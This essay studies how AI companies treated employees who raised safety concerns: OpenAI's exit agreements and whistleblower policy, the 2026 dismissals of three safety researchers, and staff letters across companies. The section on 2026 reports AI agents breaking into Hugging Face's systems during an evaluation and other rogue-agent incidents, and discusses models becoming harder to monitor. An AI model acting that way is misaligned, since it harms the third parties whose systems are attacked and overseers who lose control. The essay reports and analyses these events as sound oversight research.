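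In July, The Washington Post (2024) reported that whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), alleging that OpenAI's agreements illegally kept employees from warning regulators about risks. According to NDTV, they also said that staff had to give up their right to the compensation that federal law offers whistleblowers. Keeping employees from talking to regulators was a more serious charge than the one in Vox's articles, because a company has a much weaker excuse for it than for keeping them from talking to journalists. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to OpenAI about its policies, which he said "appear to cast a chilling effect" on whistleblowers (ABC News, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*).

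Former employees also fought OpenAI's plan to restructure. In April 2025, nine of them joined more than 20 other people in a letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene (Goldman, 2025). They objected that the plan would free the business from its nonprofit parent's control. When OpenAI completed its restructuring later that year, the nonprofit kept control. The former employees got much of what they wanted, although it's hard to say how much their letter contributed.

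### The Raising Concerns Policy

In October 2024, OpenAI published its internal rules for whistleblowers, the three-page *Raising Concerns Policy*. The policy banned retaliation and stated that staff could take complaints to government agencies. A 13-page version followed in January 2026.

Under the newer rules, OpenAI (2026) expects employees to raise safety concerns first during normal work, for example when a team is preparing a launch. If that fails or feels uncomfortable, they can go to the Compliance team or use the anonymous hotline that it runs. Compliance then consults experts on the subject. It may conclude that the right people have already considered the concern, or it may pass the concern to senior leaders or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

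OpenAI states that this process is "not considered a formal investigation". It is meant to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. An engineer who thinks a model is too dangerous to release might therefore hear that the proper executives have looked into it and disagree. There is a case for this, because people disagree about AI risks in good faith and a compliance officer cannot settle the question. But the process guarantees only that someone will hear the objection. Employees who report an intentional breach of OpenAI's safety policies have more recourse, because the company treats such a breach as misconduct and assigns an investigator to credible allegations.

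The policy partly meets the requests of the "Right to Warn" signers. Employees can report anonymously, and they can approach regulators without telling OpenAI. But they have no independent organisation to turn to, and OpenAI lists leaks to the media as an example of misconduct. Outside the European Union, where the law protects some public disclosures, the policy does not protect employees who go to a newspaper after trying every official route.

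The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies, had earlier sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. AIWI judged in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that the new version at least partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. It called the policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI company had published. Its remaining complaints were fairly basic. Employees have no stated way to appeal, it is unclear how independent Compliance is from executives and company lawyers, and staff may not be able to enforce the promise of no retaliation in court. OpenAI also doesn't commit to publishing figures on reports, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone uses the system. AIWI assessed only the written policy, which OpenAI could follow well or badly.

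Staff pressure probably explains some of this. AIWI notes that OpenAI first published its policy after the exit agreements came to light. Legislation is another likely cause of the 2026 revision. Drew points out in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that California and the European Union had passed laws protecting whistleblowers at AI companies. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations.

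### A dismissal and an abandoned product

In early January 2026, the month the longer policy appeared, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy. Altman had announced the previous October that ChatGPT would get an "adult mode" for sexual conversations. Anonymous sources told The Wall Street Journal that Beiermeister had opposed it, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* adds that she had raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation.

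OpenAI told Beiermeister it was dismissing her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". She had been on leave before the dismissal, according to the Journal article republished by The Currency. The company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Nobody has published evidence that would let an outsider decide between these accounts.

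Colleagues who shared her doubts about adult mode would have seen an executive object to it and then lose her job, and they may have had no way of checking why. That could discourage others from objecting even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, but whether it did is unknown.

In March, OpenAI shelved adult mode indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reports that some employees doubted the feature served the company's mission, and outside advisers worried that users would form unhealthy attachments. Engineers had trouble stopping the models from producing illegal material, and the system for estimating users' ages was wrong about 10% of the time. Investors saw a large risk to OpenAI's reputation for a "relatively small upside".

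Beiermeister's side won the argument about two months after she lost her job. This is probably the best example from this period of OpenAI changing a product after staff raised safety objections, but it is weak evidence that such objections can succeed on their own, because the investors' objection may have been decisive.

In February 2026 OpenAI also closed its mission alignment team, a seven-person group it had formed in 2024 to keep AGI development true to the company's founding aim. The group had inherited some of Brundage's projects. Tech Brew, citing Platformer, reports that the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, said the research was "wrapping up" and took the new title of "chief futurist". This was at least the third such team OpenAI had closed in two years. A closure doesn't necessarily end the work, and Kokotajlo acknowledged that some former members of Superalignment were able to continue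 similar projects elsewhere in the company. But researchers moved into product groups may find it harder to raise concerns with executives than a team leader, who can do so as part of the job.

The same week, the researcher Zoë Hitzig announced her resignation in a New York Times article, warning that advertising in ChatGPT would give OpenAI strong incentives to break its own rules.

### Was the leadership crisis responsible?

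The table below covers only people who had formed a concern and made it known somehow.

| Objection | Voiced inside | Taken outside | Heeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little computing power for Superalignment, 2024 | Yes, by Leike | Yes, when he resigned | No; OpenAI dissolved the team |
| Ban on criticism in exit agreements, 2024 | Yes, after the press report | Yes, by Kokotajlo | Yes, within a week |
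| Other limits on warning the public or regulators, 2024 | Not known | Yes, by former and anonymous staff | Partly, in the written policy |
| OpenAI not ready for AGI, 2024 | Yes, by Brundage | Yes, when he resigned | Not known |
| Loss of nonprofit control, 2025 | Not known | Yes, by former staff | Largely |
| Adult mode, 2025–26 | Yes, by Beiermeister and others | Through anonymous sources | Yes, with investors also opposed |

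OpenAI gave way on contracts, written rules, its legal structure and a product its investors disliked. None of these concessions involved delaying a major new model or giving safety researchers more computing power, either of which would have cost the company more.

The best argument that the crisis suppressed dissent is that it changed the board. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the removal of three directors focused on AGI safety "sort of sealed the deal". Before the crisis, Sutskever could send the outside directors a memo about Altman and expect them to take it seriously. A year later, an employee with a similar memo would have had to send it to a board that had publicly declared full confidence in Altman. That employee might have decided that sending it was pointless, even if they were no more afraid to do so than before.

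The anonymity of so many critics is weaker evidence. Employees in most industries avoid criticising their employer by name, and nobody has comparable figures for OpenAI before 2023. The critics also had reasons to stay anonymous that were unrelated to the crisis, such as confidentiality agreements.

The conflict over safety began before the crisis. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, reportedly after trying to push Altman out over safety, although Anthropic disputes that account. Leike wrote in May 2024 that safety had been losing ground "over the past years", which must include time before November 2023. Kokotajlo had also begun to think about leaving before the board fired Altman.

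Platformer describes a similar sequence at Meta, Google and Twitter. A company hires idealistic people to prevent harm, loses interest as commercial pressure grows, and breaks up the team when its members complain. This can happen without a failed attempt to remove the chief executive. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a year before its crisis, and its enormous success could have pushed safety research aside whoever sat on the board. Safety staff were leaving other companies too. In the week Hitzig resigned, Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, left Anthropic and wrote of constant pressure to "set aside what matters most".

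Growth also changed the makeup of OpenAI's staff, which rose from 770 at the time of the crisis to about 1,700 in late 2024. By Kokotajlo's count, the share working on AGI safety fell from about 4% to about 1%. Even if those who remained were as outspoken as before, a typical employee would have heard far fewer objections from them. Rivals had also been courting OpenAI's researchers since the weekend of the dismissal, and Sutskever founded his own company, Safe Superintelligence. Hirschman's railway example applies quite well here, because the people who cared most about safety were also among those who could most easily work on it elsewhere.

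The crisis probably had some effect. It removed directors a worried employee might have turned to, and the unusually fast departures of 2024 suggest that it hastened some exits that were already likely. But ChatGPT's commercial success could account for much of the rest, and there is little direct evidence that the people who stayed became more afraid to speak. The rise in public criticism doesn't show that they became bolder either, since much of it came from former employees whom OpenAI had just released from a ban on criticizing the company.

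Signing the staff letter did not permanently commit employees to supporting Altman. At least one signer, speaking anonymously, told The Obsolete Newsletter that they had changed their mind after learning more about what had happened. Brundage was among the earliest to sign. Less than a year later, as he was leaving OpenAI, he wrote publicly that neither it nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI.

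## OpenAI in 2026: a safety crisis and three dismissals

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. Staff responding to this safety crisis had to work out why the company had lost control of its agents, whereas in 2023 they had to choose between rival leaders. Employees who had already been worrying about losing control of agents could now point to an example.

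This type of crisis should make safety dissent easier, if any type does. Events at OpenAI roughly fitted that expectation for about two months. Then the company dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the break-in.

### What OpenAI opened up

OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, to investigate. It let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine internal records about the break-in, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR published a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The investigators called their work "brief", but it showed outsiders how large the attack was and how badly the agents had behaved.

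OpenAI also reviewed its agents' other recent activity and notified organisations whose systems they had affected. By 16 October it had published 19 accounts of its agents' misbehaviour, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised to give outside evaluators "employee level" access to the company.

This was far more than OpenAI disclosed after the leadership crisis. In 2024 the company published its own summary of WilmerHale's findings, whereas in 2026 the outside investigators published their own report. It isn't clear how much credit OpenAI's staff deserve, because Altman's promise followed a similar one by Anthropic, and by then a researcher's resignation there had drawn lawmakers' attention to the risks.

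Some employees pressed for more caution. In July, 394 of them signed a cross-company letter in favour of slowing the development of the most advanced AI. In September, all three researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed posted on X about safety concerns or in support of pacing development, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting.

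The investigation also changed what some people's jobs involved. Somebody at OpenAI had to explain to METR what had gone wrong, and had to be frank for the investigation to be useful. The company had asked for these conversations, so they weren't dissent. But an employee who spends weeks discussing a failure with outside experts will probably mention worries that nobody asked about, and may not know exactly what they are authorised to discuss.

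### The dismissals

On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. A week later the three published a letter to the company, and each posted an account of the dismissal on X.

Tomek Korbak worked on chain-of-thought monitorability, which is the extent to which people can tell what a model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. He had helped investigate why monitorability had dropped in OpenAI's Astra-class models, and he was METR's technical point of contact during the investigation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports Korbak's statement that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge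 and walked him out. The only reason anyone gave him was how he had communicated with METR. Korbak said that "Talking to METR was my job," and that he got nothing in writing and no details of what he had done wrong.

Mikita Balesni helped found Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems pursue aims their developers didn't intend. At OpenAI he worked on similar evaluations and on monitorability, and he took part in the Hugging Face investigation. He was also trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. He says that in his exit call OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies.

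Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. She had coined "pacing", the term the July letter made popular. She says OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and the IT department didn't remove it when she asked. The executive's messages appeared among her own, and when she opened a sensitive one by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

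Wang's case differs from the other two because the reason she reports for her dismissal has nothing to do with outside evaluators. OpenAI may have been responding to a genuine security breach that happened to involve a safety researcher, or the stated reason may be an excuse. An outsider could reasonably believe one of the three accounts and not another.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their four-page letter, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council because these bodies oversee safety at OpenAI. They denied giving The Information the material for a September article about a supposed new model design that would be harder to monitor. They argued that leaking it would have made little sense, because the article had damaged their efforts to agree limits on such designs with other companies.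 They had also heard a rumour about the sharing of a board-level memo, but nobody at OpenAI had ever raised the matter with them.

They defended Balesni's outside contacts, saying he had discussed the work with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. They said Korbak had tried to follow the rules on dealing with METR, but these were "being developed in real time".

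Their three recommendations were fairly modest. They wanted OpenAI to keep its promise to bring outside auditors into the company, to keep its models monitorable, and to support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety organisations, including by setting clear rules on how employees may work with them. The letter closes with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which hundreds of employees posted in November 2023 when they wanted Altman back.

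### OpenAI's account, and what nobody has documented

OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a significant breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out".

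OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. This suggests that the work with the evaluators was part of the problem, which would fit what Korbak and Balesni say they heard. But OpenAI didn't connect the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini.

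OpenAI also shared an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader praised the three researchers' contributions to safety and "strongly" agreed with their recommendations. The memo included the assurance that "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

OpenAI has not disclosed what information the researchers mishandled. Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, reports that the company did not directly answer questions about which policies they had broken or how it protects employees who raise safety concerns. The researchers haven't proved their side either. Their letter doesn't reproduce Wang's requests to the IT department or any messages in which managers approved Balesni's contacts. If those records exist, they are probably on OpenAI's systems, which the three can no longer use. OpenAI could therefore settle more of the dispute than the researchers can, but it may have ordinary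 reasons not to, such as the risk of a lawsuit or of revealing the same information again.

Both accounts could be largely true. Someone can share too much with METR while sincerely trying to make an investigation work, and a company can enforce a confidentiality rule against that person without objecting to their views on safety. A company can also enforce the rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. To tell whether OpenAI did this, an outsider would need to know how it treated other employees who broke the same rules, and nobody has published that.

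The dismissals of 2026 are therefore poor evidence that OpenAI punishes safety dissent. If OpenAI dismissed people just for speaking out, several hundred signers of the July letter would have been at risk. But a company that wanted to discourage critics could do so by dismissing a few prominent ones with technical knowledge and good outside contacts, and that description fits these three fairly well.

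### How a justified dismissal can silence people

According to Forlini, Wang wrote on X that anyone still at OpenAI who voiced concerns or worked closely with outside safety organisations "could be next". Korbak and colleagues wrote that their dismissals were "chilling the open culture" at OpenAI. Like Beiermeister's dismissal, theirs could have this effect even if the company was in the right, because most colleagues saw the outcome and not the reasons.

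An invented example makes this clearer. Suppose that an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that OpenAI punishes people for being candid with outside evaluators. If it does, a frank conversation with METR carries a 20% risk of dismissal. If it doesn't, the risk is 1%, since anyone can break a confidentiality rule by accident. The engineer's overall estimate of the risk is

0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 1% = 2.9%

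OpenAI then dismisses three colleagues without a full explanation. The engineer reckons that this is three times as likely to happen at a company that punishes candour as at one that doesn't. The odds that OpenAI punishes candour rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25%, and the estimated risk becomes

0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 1% = 5.75%

The engineer's estimate of the risk has doubled, even though the engineer still thinks OpenAI probably doesn't punish candour. If the company had shown staff convincing proof of ordinary misconduct, the dismissals would have been no evidence of its attitude to candour, and the estimate would have stayed at 2.9%.

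A second engineer might believe OpenAI's account completely. This person still thinks there is only a 10% chance that the company punishes candour, but has learned that it dismisses people for mishandling information in dealings with outsiders, and has no idea which information or which dealings. The risk of crossing the line by accident might now look more like 5% than 1%:

0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 5% = 6.5%

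With these numbers, the engineer who trusts the company ends up more cautious than the one who has become suspicious of it. Both will tell METR less, because when you don't know exactly what a rule forbids, it makes sense to avoid anything it might forbid. Korbak and colleagues similarly wrote that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, everyone is "left guessing where the line is".

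The numbers are made up, and real employees don't do this arithmetic. But Milliken and colleagues' interviewees learned to keep quiet partly by watching what happened to others, and people at OpenAI plausibly would too. The effect should be strongest among those whose work resembles Korbak's, because they have the most contact with evaluators and the most to tell them.

It is harder to establish whether this has happened at OpenAI. The main published evidence is what the three researchers have said, and they have an obvious interest in the matter and no longer worked at the company. They seem to have stayed in touch with people who did, since Wang wrote of hearing that staff were "being told vague rumors internally to discredit us". That contact is a reason to take their warning seriously, but it doesn't show how many employees became more guarded, or for how long.

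### What California law protects

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, forbids developers of the most advanced AI models to retaliate against employees for certain disclosures. As enacted, this protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That leaves out most people at an AI company, including an ordinary engineer who stumbles on a problem, but all three researchers would have had a good claim to be covered.

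The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a "catastrophic risk". Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A general worry that safety research has too little computing power probably wouldn't qualify.

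SB 53 also limits protection to disclosures made to the state attorney general, federal authorities, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. An OpenAI researcher who reported a sufficiently serious danger to the attorney general would therefore be protected, but one who told only METR, an outside evaluator, apparently would not, even though OpenAI had invited METR in.

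Balesni's position is more complicated because he also spoke to board members and executives. If he warned someone with authority over him that falling monitorability created a danger large enough for SB 53 to cover, the law might protect that warning. He would still have to show that the warning was connected to his dismissal, and he and OpenAI disagree about why he was dismissed.

The gap is a little surprising given the advice California received. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom had requested, recommended whistleblower protections and "safe harbors", or legal shelter, for outside evaluators as ways to make AI companies more transparent. Whistleblower protections would help employees who go to the authorities, and safe harbors would help the evaluators, but an employee who talks to an evaluator would need a further protection.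 OpenAI's own Raising Concerns Policy, described in the previous section, doesn't fill the gap, because the only independent organisations it offers staff are government agencies.

### After the dismissals

The argument inside OpenAI continued after the dismissals. On 9 October Forlini described a debate over the dismissals that was taking place both on social media and "inside the walls of OpenAI". Wang called on employees to "take a stand now", and the three asked the company to circulate their letter widely to staff.

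Colleagues who wanted to help had less reason to act together than they had in 2023. When the board dismissed Altman, employees stood to lose a share sale and perhaps the company itself. Dismissing three safety researchers put nobody else's equity at risk, and no rival was offering to hire the entire staff. An employee who defended the researchers also had to vouch for people accused of misconduct without having seen the evidence.

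OpenAI dismissed the researchers but has been more receptive to their recommendations. Balesni had worried that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR. On 16 November, however, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR would be one of four organisations to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The others were Apollo Research, which Balesni had helped to found; Transluce; and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

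METR's new work goes beyond investigating one incident. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, of OpenAI's systems for monitoring its models.

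This still falls short of what Altman promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot "much more restrictive" than "employee level" access. Korbak and colleagues had understood the promise to mean ongoing access, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assignment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six staying for four months under "scoped rules of access". Mowshowitz was glad the assessments were happening at all, since nobody had forced OpenAI to arrange them, but he thought the company appeared to be retreating from Altman's pledge. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable, so some of the open criticism came from people who had already left, as in 2024.

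There is no evidence that the dismissals caused the narrower terms. OpenAI might have preferred a limited pilot anyway, because outsiders with an employee's access could see many trade secrets. The outcome is evidence against the most pessimistic interpretation of the October events, which was that OpenAI wanted no outside evaluators at all. It also resembles the dispute over adult mode, in which the company came around to Ryan Beiermeister's position after she lost her job. In both cases OpenAI accepted at least part of what the objectors wanted, but colleagues deciding whether to speak up would also have noticed that the objectors lost their jobs.

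For those colleagues, the most important part of the new arrangement may be its rule about conversations with the assessors. The assessors can talk to OpenAI's researchers and engineers, so employees now have an approved way to discuss safety with outsiders, which removes some of the uncertainty Korbak complained of. But Apollo can't publish anything based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

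The rule is a reasonable guard against gossip and honest mistakes, but it works less well for an employee with an unwelcome concern. Apollo would presumably have to describe a claim to OpenAI to get it confirmed, and if only a few people could have known about the problem, managers might guess who had raised it. Employees who fear being identified may therefore censor themselves, as Homewood and colleagues warned staff might do with outside reviewers.

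## Anthropic and the cross-company staff letters of 2026

Five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on military use of its AI model, Claude. Staff rallied behind their chief executive, Dario Amodei, as people often do when they face an outside threat. But he was defending safety limits, so employees could support him and speak up for safety at the same time. It is much harder to tell what happened to employees who thought Amodei himself was taking too many risks.

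### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Some Anthropic employees had doubts about military work well before the dispute. In November 2024 the company announced a partnership with Amazon and the data-mining firm Palantir to give US defence and intelligence agencies access to Claude. Some employees asked whether there were accountability mechanisms and whether the military might use Claude in operations that killed people. Amodei reassured them that the work was more mundane, according to *A 'Vibe Battle' Shattered Pentagon's Tie with Anthropic* (2026).

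Questions of this kind later became dangerous for the company. In Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026), a senior official said Anthropic had asked whether the military used its software in the raid that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. The official said this "caused real concerns" because it implied that Anthropic might disapprove. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon. Whoever is right, employees could see that the government might consider it disloyal even to ask how it used Claude.

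Amodei was willing to let the military use AI. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February, Amodei (2026) stressed that Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "any lawful purpose", and he refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon gave him until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If he refused, Anthropic could lose a $200 million contract or, worse, the Pentagon could label it a "supply-chain risk", which would stop companies that work with the military from using its technology.

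The contract was worth about 0.05% of Anthropic's $380 billion valuation, so the designation was a greater threat than losing the contract. The Pentagon imposed it. A federal judge, Rita Lin, blocked most of the designation in March and ruled in August that the blacklisting was illegal, but the Pentagon still stopped using Anthropic's products.

### Did Anthropic's critics go quiet?

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Amodei's position "has won support from his employees", and Common Dreams reported that several of them praised him publicly. Neither report establishes what share of the staff agreed. The refusal also helped Anthropic's business, at least with consumers, as Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts. Employees could therefore support Amodei without choosing between their principles and the value of their shares.

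OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline. In a memo to staff, relayed by The Decoder, Amodei accused Sam Altman of "undercutting our public support" and so making it easier for the administration to punish Anthropic. Semafor considered the memo needless, since everyone at the company already knew Amodei's opinion of the Pentagon's demands. But after the memo, an employee who thought OpenAI's compromise was reasonable would have had to defend a company that Amodei had accused of deception. It is unknown whether anyone kept quiet for that reason.

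Mrinank Sharma's resignation doesn't settle the matter because he left on 9 February, before the ultimatum. His letter, according to Tech Brew, was also about "interconnected crises" that went beyond AI. In the same week, The New Yorker quoted another Anthropic researcher who often wondered if "maybe we should just stop". At least some staff were voicing serious doubts shortly before the confrontation peaked.

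Anthropic also weakened its safety policy around this time. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* presents the change as a decision to keep up with competitors rather than delay risky AI. There is little public evidence of how staff reacted, though one might expect the change to upset a safety-minded workforce more than anything the Pentagon did. Staff may have accepted the company's reasoning, or they may have thought that the middle of a fight with the government was a bad time to criticise Amodei, and outsiders can't tell which.

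The next resignation from Anthropic to attract much attention seems to have come on 8 September, more than six months after the ultimatum. That may look like a chilling effect, but such resignations were already rare. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, notes that most public rebukes of this kind had been aimed at OpenAI. Suppose that Anthropic normally has one every six months, at random. The chance of none in 6.4 months would be

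e^(−6.4/6) ≈ 0.34

If the threat had halved the rate of these resignations, the chance of a quiet half-year would be about 0.59, less than twice what it would be if the threat had no effect. A quiet half-year is therefore very weak evidence that the threat suppressed resignations, and it covers only people who resign publicly, not those who stayed and said nothing.

### What employees of rival companies wrote

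Some of the most visible support for Anthropic came from its competitors' staff. Over 60 OpenAI employees and 300 Google employees signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", according to Akim's *Same Stance, Different Dance*. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that the signers believed the government was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. They wrote, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand."

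OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating for the arrangement that Anthropic had turned down, so the signers were opposing something their own employers might do. The letter was therefore safety dissent as well as support for a rival. An OpenAI employee who objects alone to a military contract will hear that Google will take the work if OpenAI doesn't. Google employees who sign the same letter make that answer a little less convincing, but they can do little to protect the OpenAI employee's job.

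The signers assumed that each company wanted to refuse and would do so if it knew the others would too. If so, knowing where the others stood could be enough for them all to refuse. But each company might prefer to take the contract whatever its rivals did, even though all of them would be better off if they all refused. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, and the companies would need an enforceable agreement or an outside rule to solve it, because knowing each other's positions wouldn't be enough.

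OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the Pentagon's move against Anthropic. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that critics pointed out the agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns, and it soon updated the contract. The staff letter may have contributed to that change, but around 2.5 million people had also pledged to boycott the company, by Akim's account, and one-star reviews of ChatGPT had risen sharply. As with adult mode, employees had powerful allies, and it is impossible to say what they would have achieved alone.

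In March, more than 30 OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees, among them Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. They warned that punishing the company would harm American competitiveness (Fortune, 2026). The signers were objecting to the government's conduct, not their employers', so the brief wasn't safety dissent as defined here. A precedent that let the Pentagon blacklist an AI company would also have threatened Google and OpenAI, so the brief was probably fairly safe to sign.

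### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest cross-company letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. In it, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Nolan (2026) reported a day later that more than 1,200 workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta had signed. By 2 August, Willison (2026) was quoting a total of 1,324.

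The prominent signers, including Ilya Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave their names. OpenAI itself endorsed the effort. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, it agreed that the world would need to pace AI if development became fast enough "at some point in the future". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

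An OpenAI employee who signed was therefore agreeing with the chief scientist and, more or less, with the chief executive. Compare the four letters that OpenAI's staff had signed by then:

| Letter | Main request | Current OpenAI staff who signed | Position of OpenAI's leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff letter, November 2023 | Altman's return | 747 of 770 | Most executives supported it |
| "Right to Warn", June 2024 | Freedom to warn about risks | 4, all anonymously | They were the ones criticised |
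| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Limits on military AI | Over 60 | They were negotiating a military deal |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Tools for slowing AI if needed | 394 | The company endorsed it |

The letters that leaders welcomed got far more signatures. Fear probably isn't the only reason. The letters asked for different things, and many people who want the option of slowing AI don't object to military contracts. OpenAI also grew between the letters, and the February dispute left little time to collect names. But we would expect this pattern if employees consider their leaders' views before signing.

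As in 2023, leaders' support also makes a signature less informative, because some signers may just be going along with colleagues. "Pacing the Frontier" was easy for executives to praise because it didn't ask any company to stop doing anything. A letter asking OpenAI to delay its next model would have been a much better test. OpenAI's endorsement also didn't guarantee anyone's job. Two months later, the company dismissed Jasmine Wang, who had coined "pacing", for disputed reasons.

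The letter did improve on February's by asking the government for a way to slow all AI companies down together. That is the right request if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios suggested. Employees could also make it without accusing their own employer of being worse than its rivals, which must have made the letter easier to sign.

### The "Anthropic whistleblower"

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked earlier, of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). CBS News also covered his warning in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*.

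He became known as a whistleblower through Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), but he hadn't exposed any hidden wrongdoing. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners. He left after only four months, two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, which makes it hard to dismiss his warning as an attempt to talk up the share price. He still owned equity in OpenAI, however.

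Coxon said Anthropic "sometimes feels like there's maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which can help justify pressing ahead. This can weaken dissent even if nobody is afraid to speak. If staff believe a less responsible competitor will win unless they keep going, they can listen politely to almost any objection and still reject it. Coxon's remark is one man's impression after a short stay, but it fits the reasoning Anthropic's researchers give in public.

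Two of them, both still employed there, supported him within a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers continue partly because of commercial pressure. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

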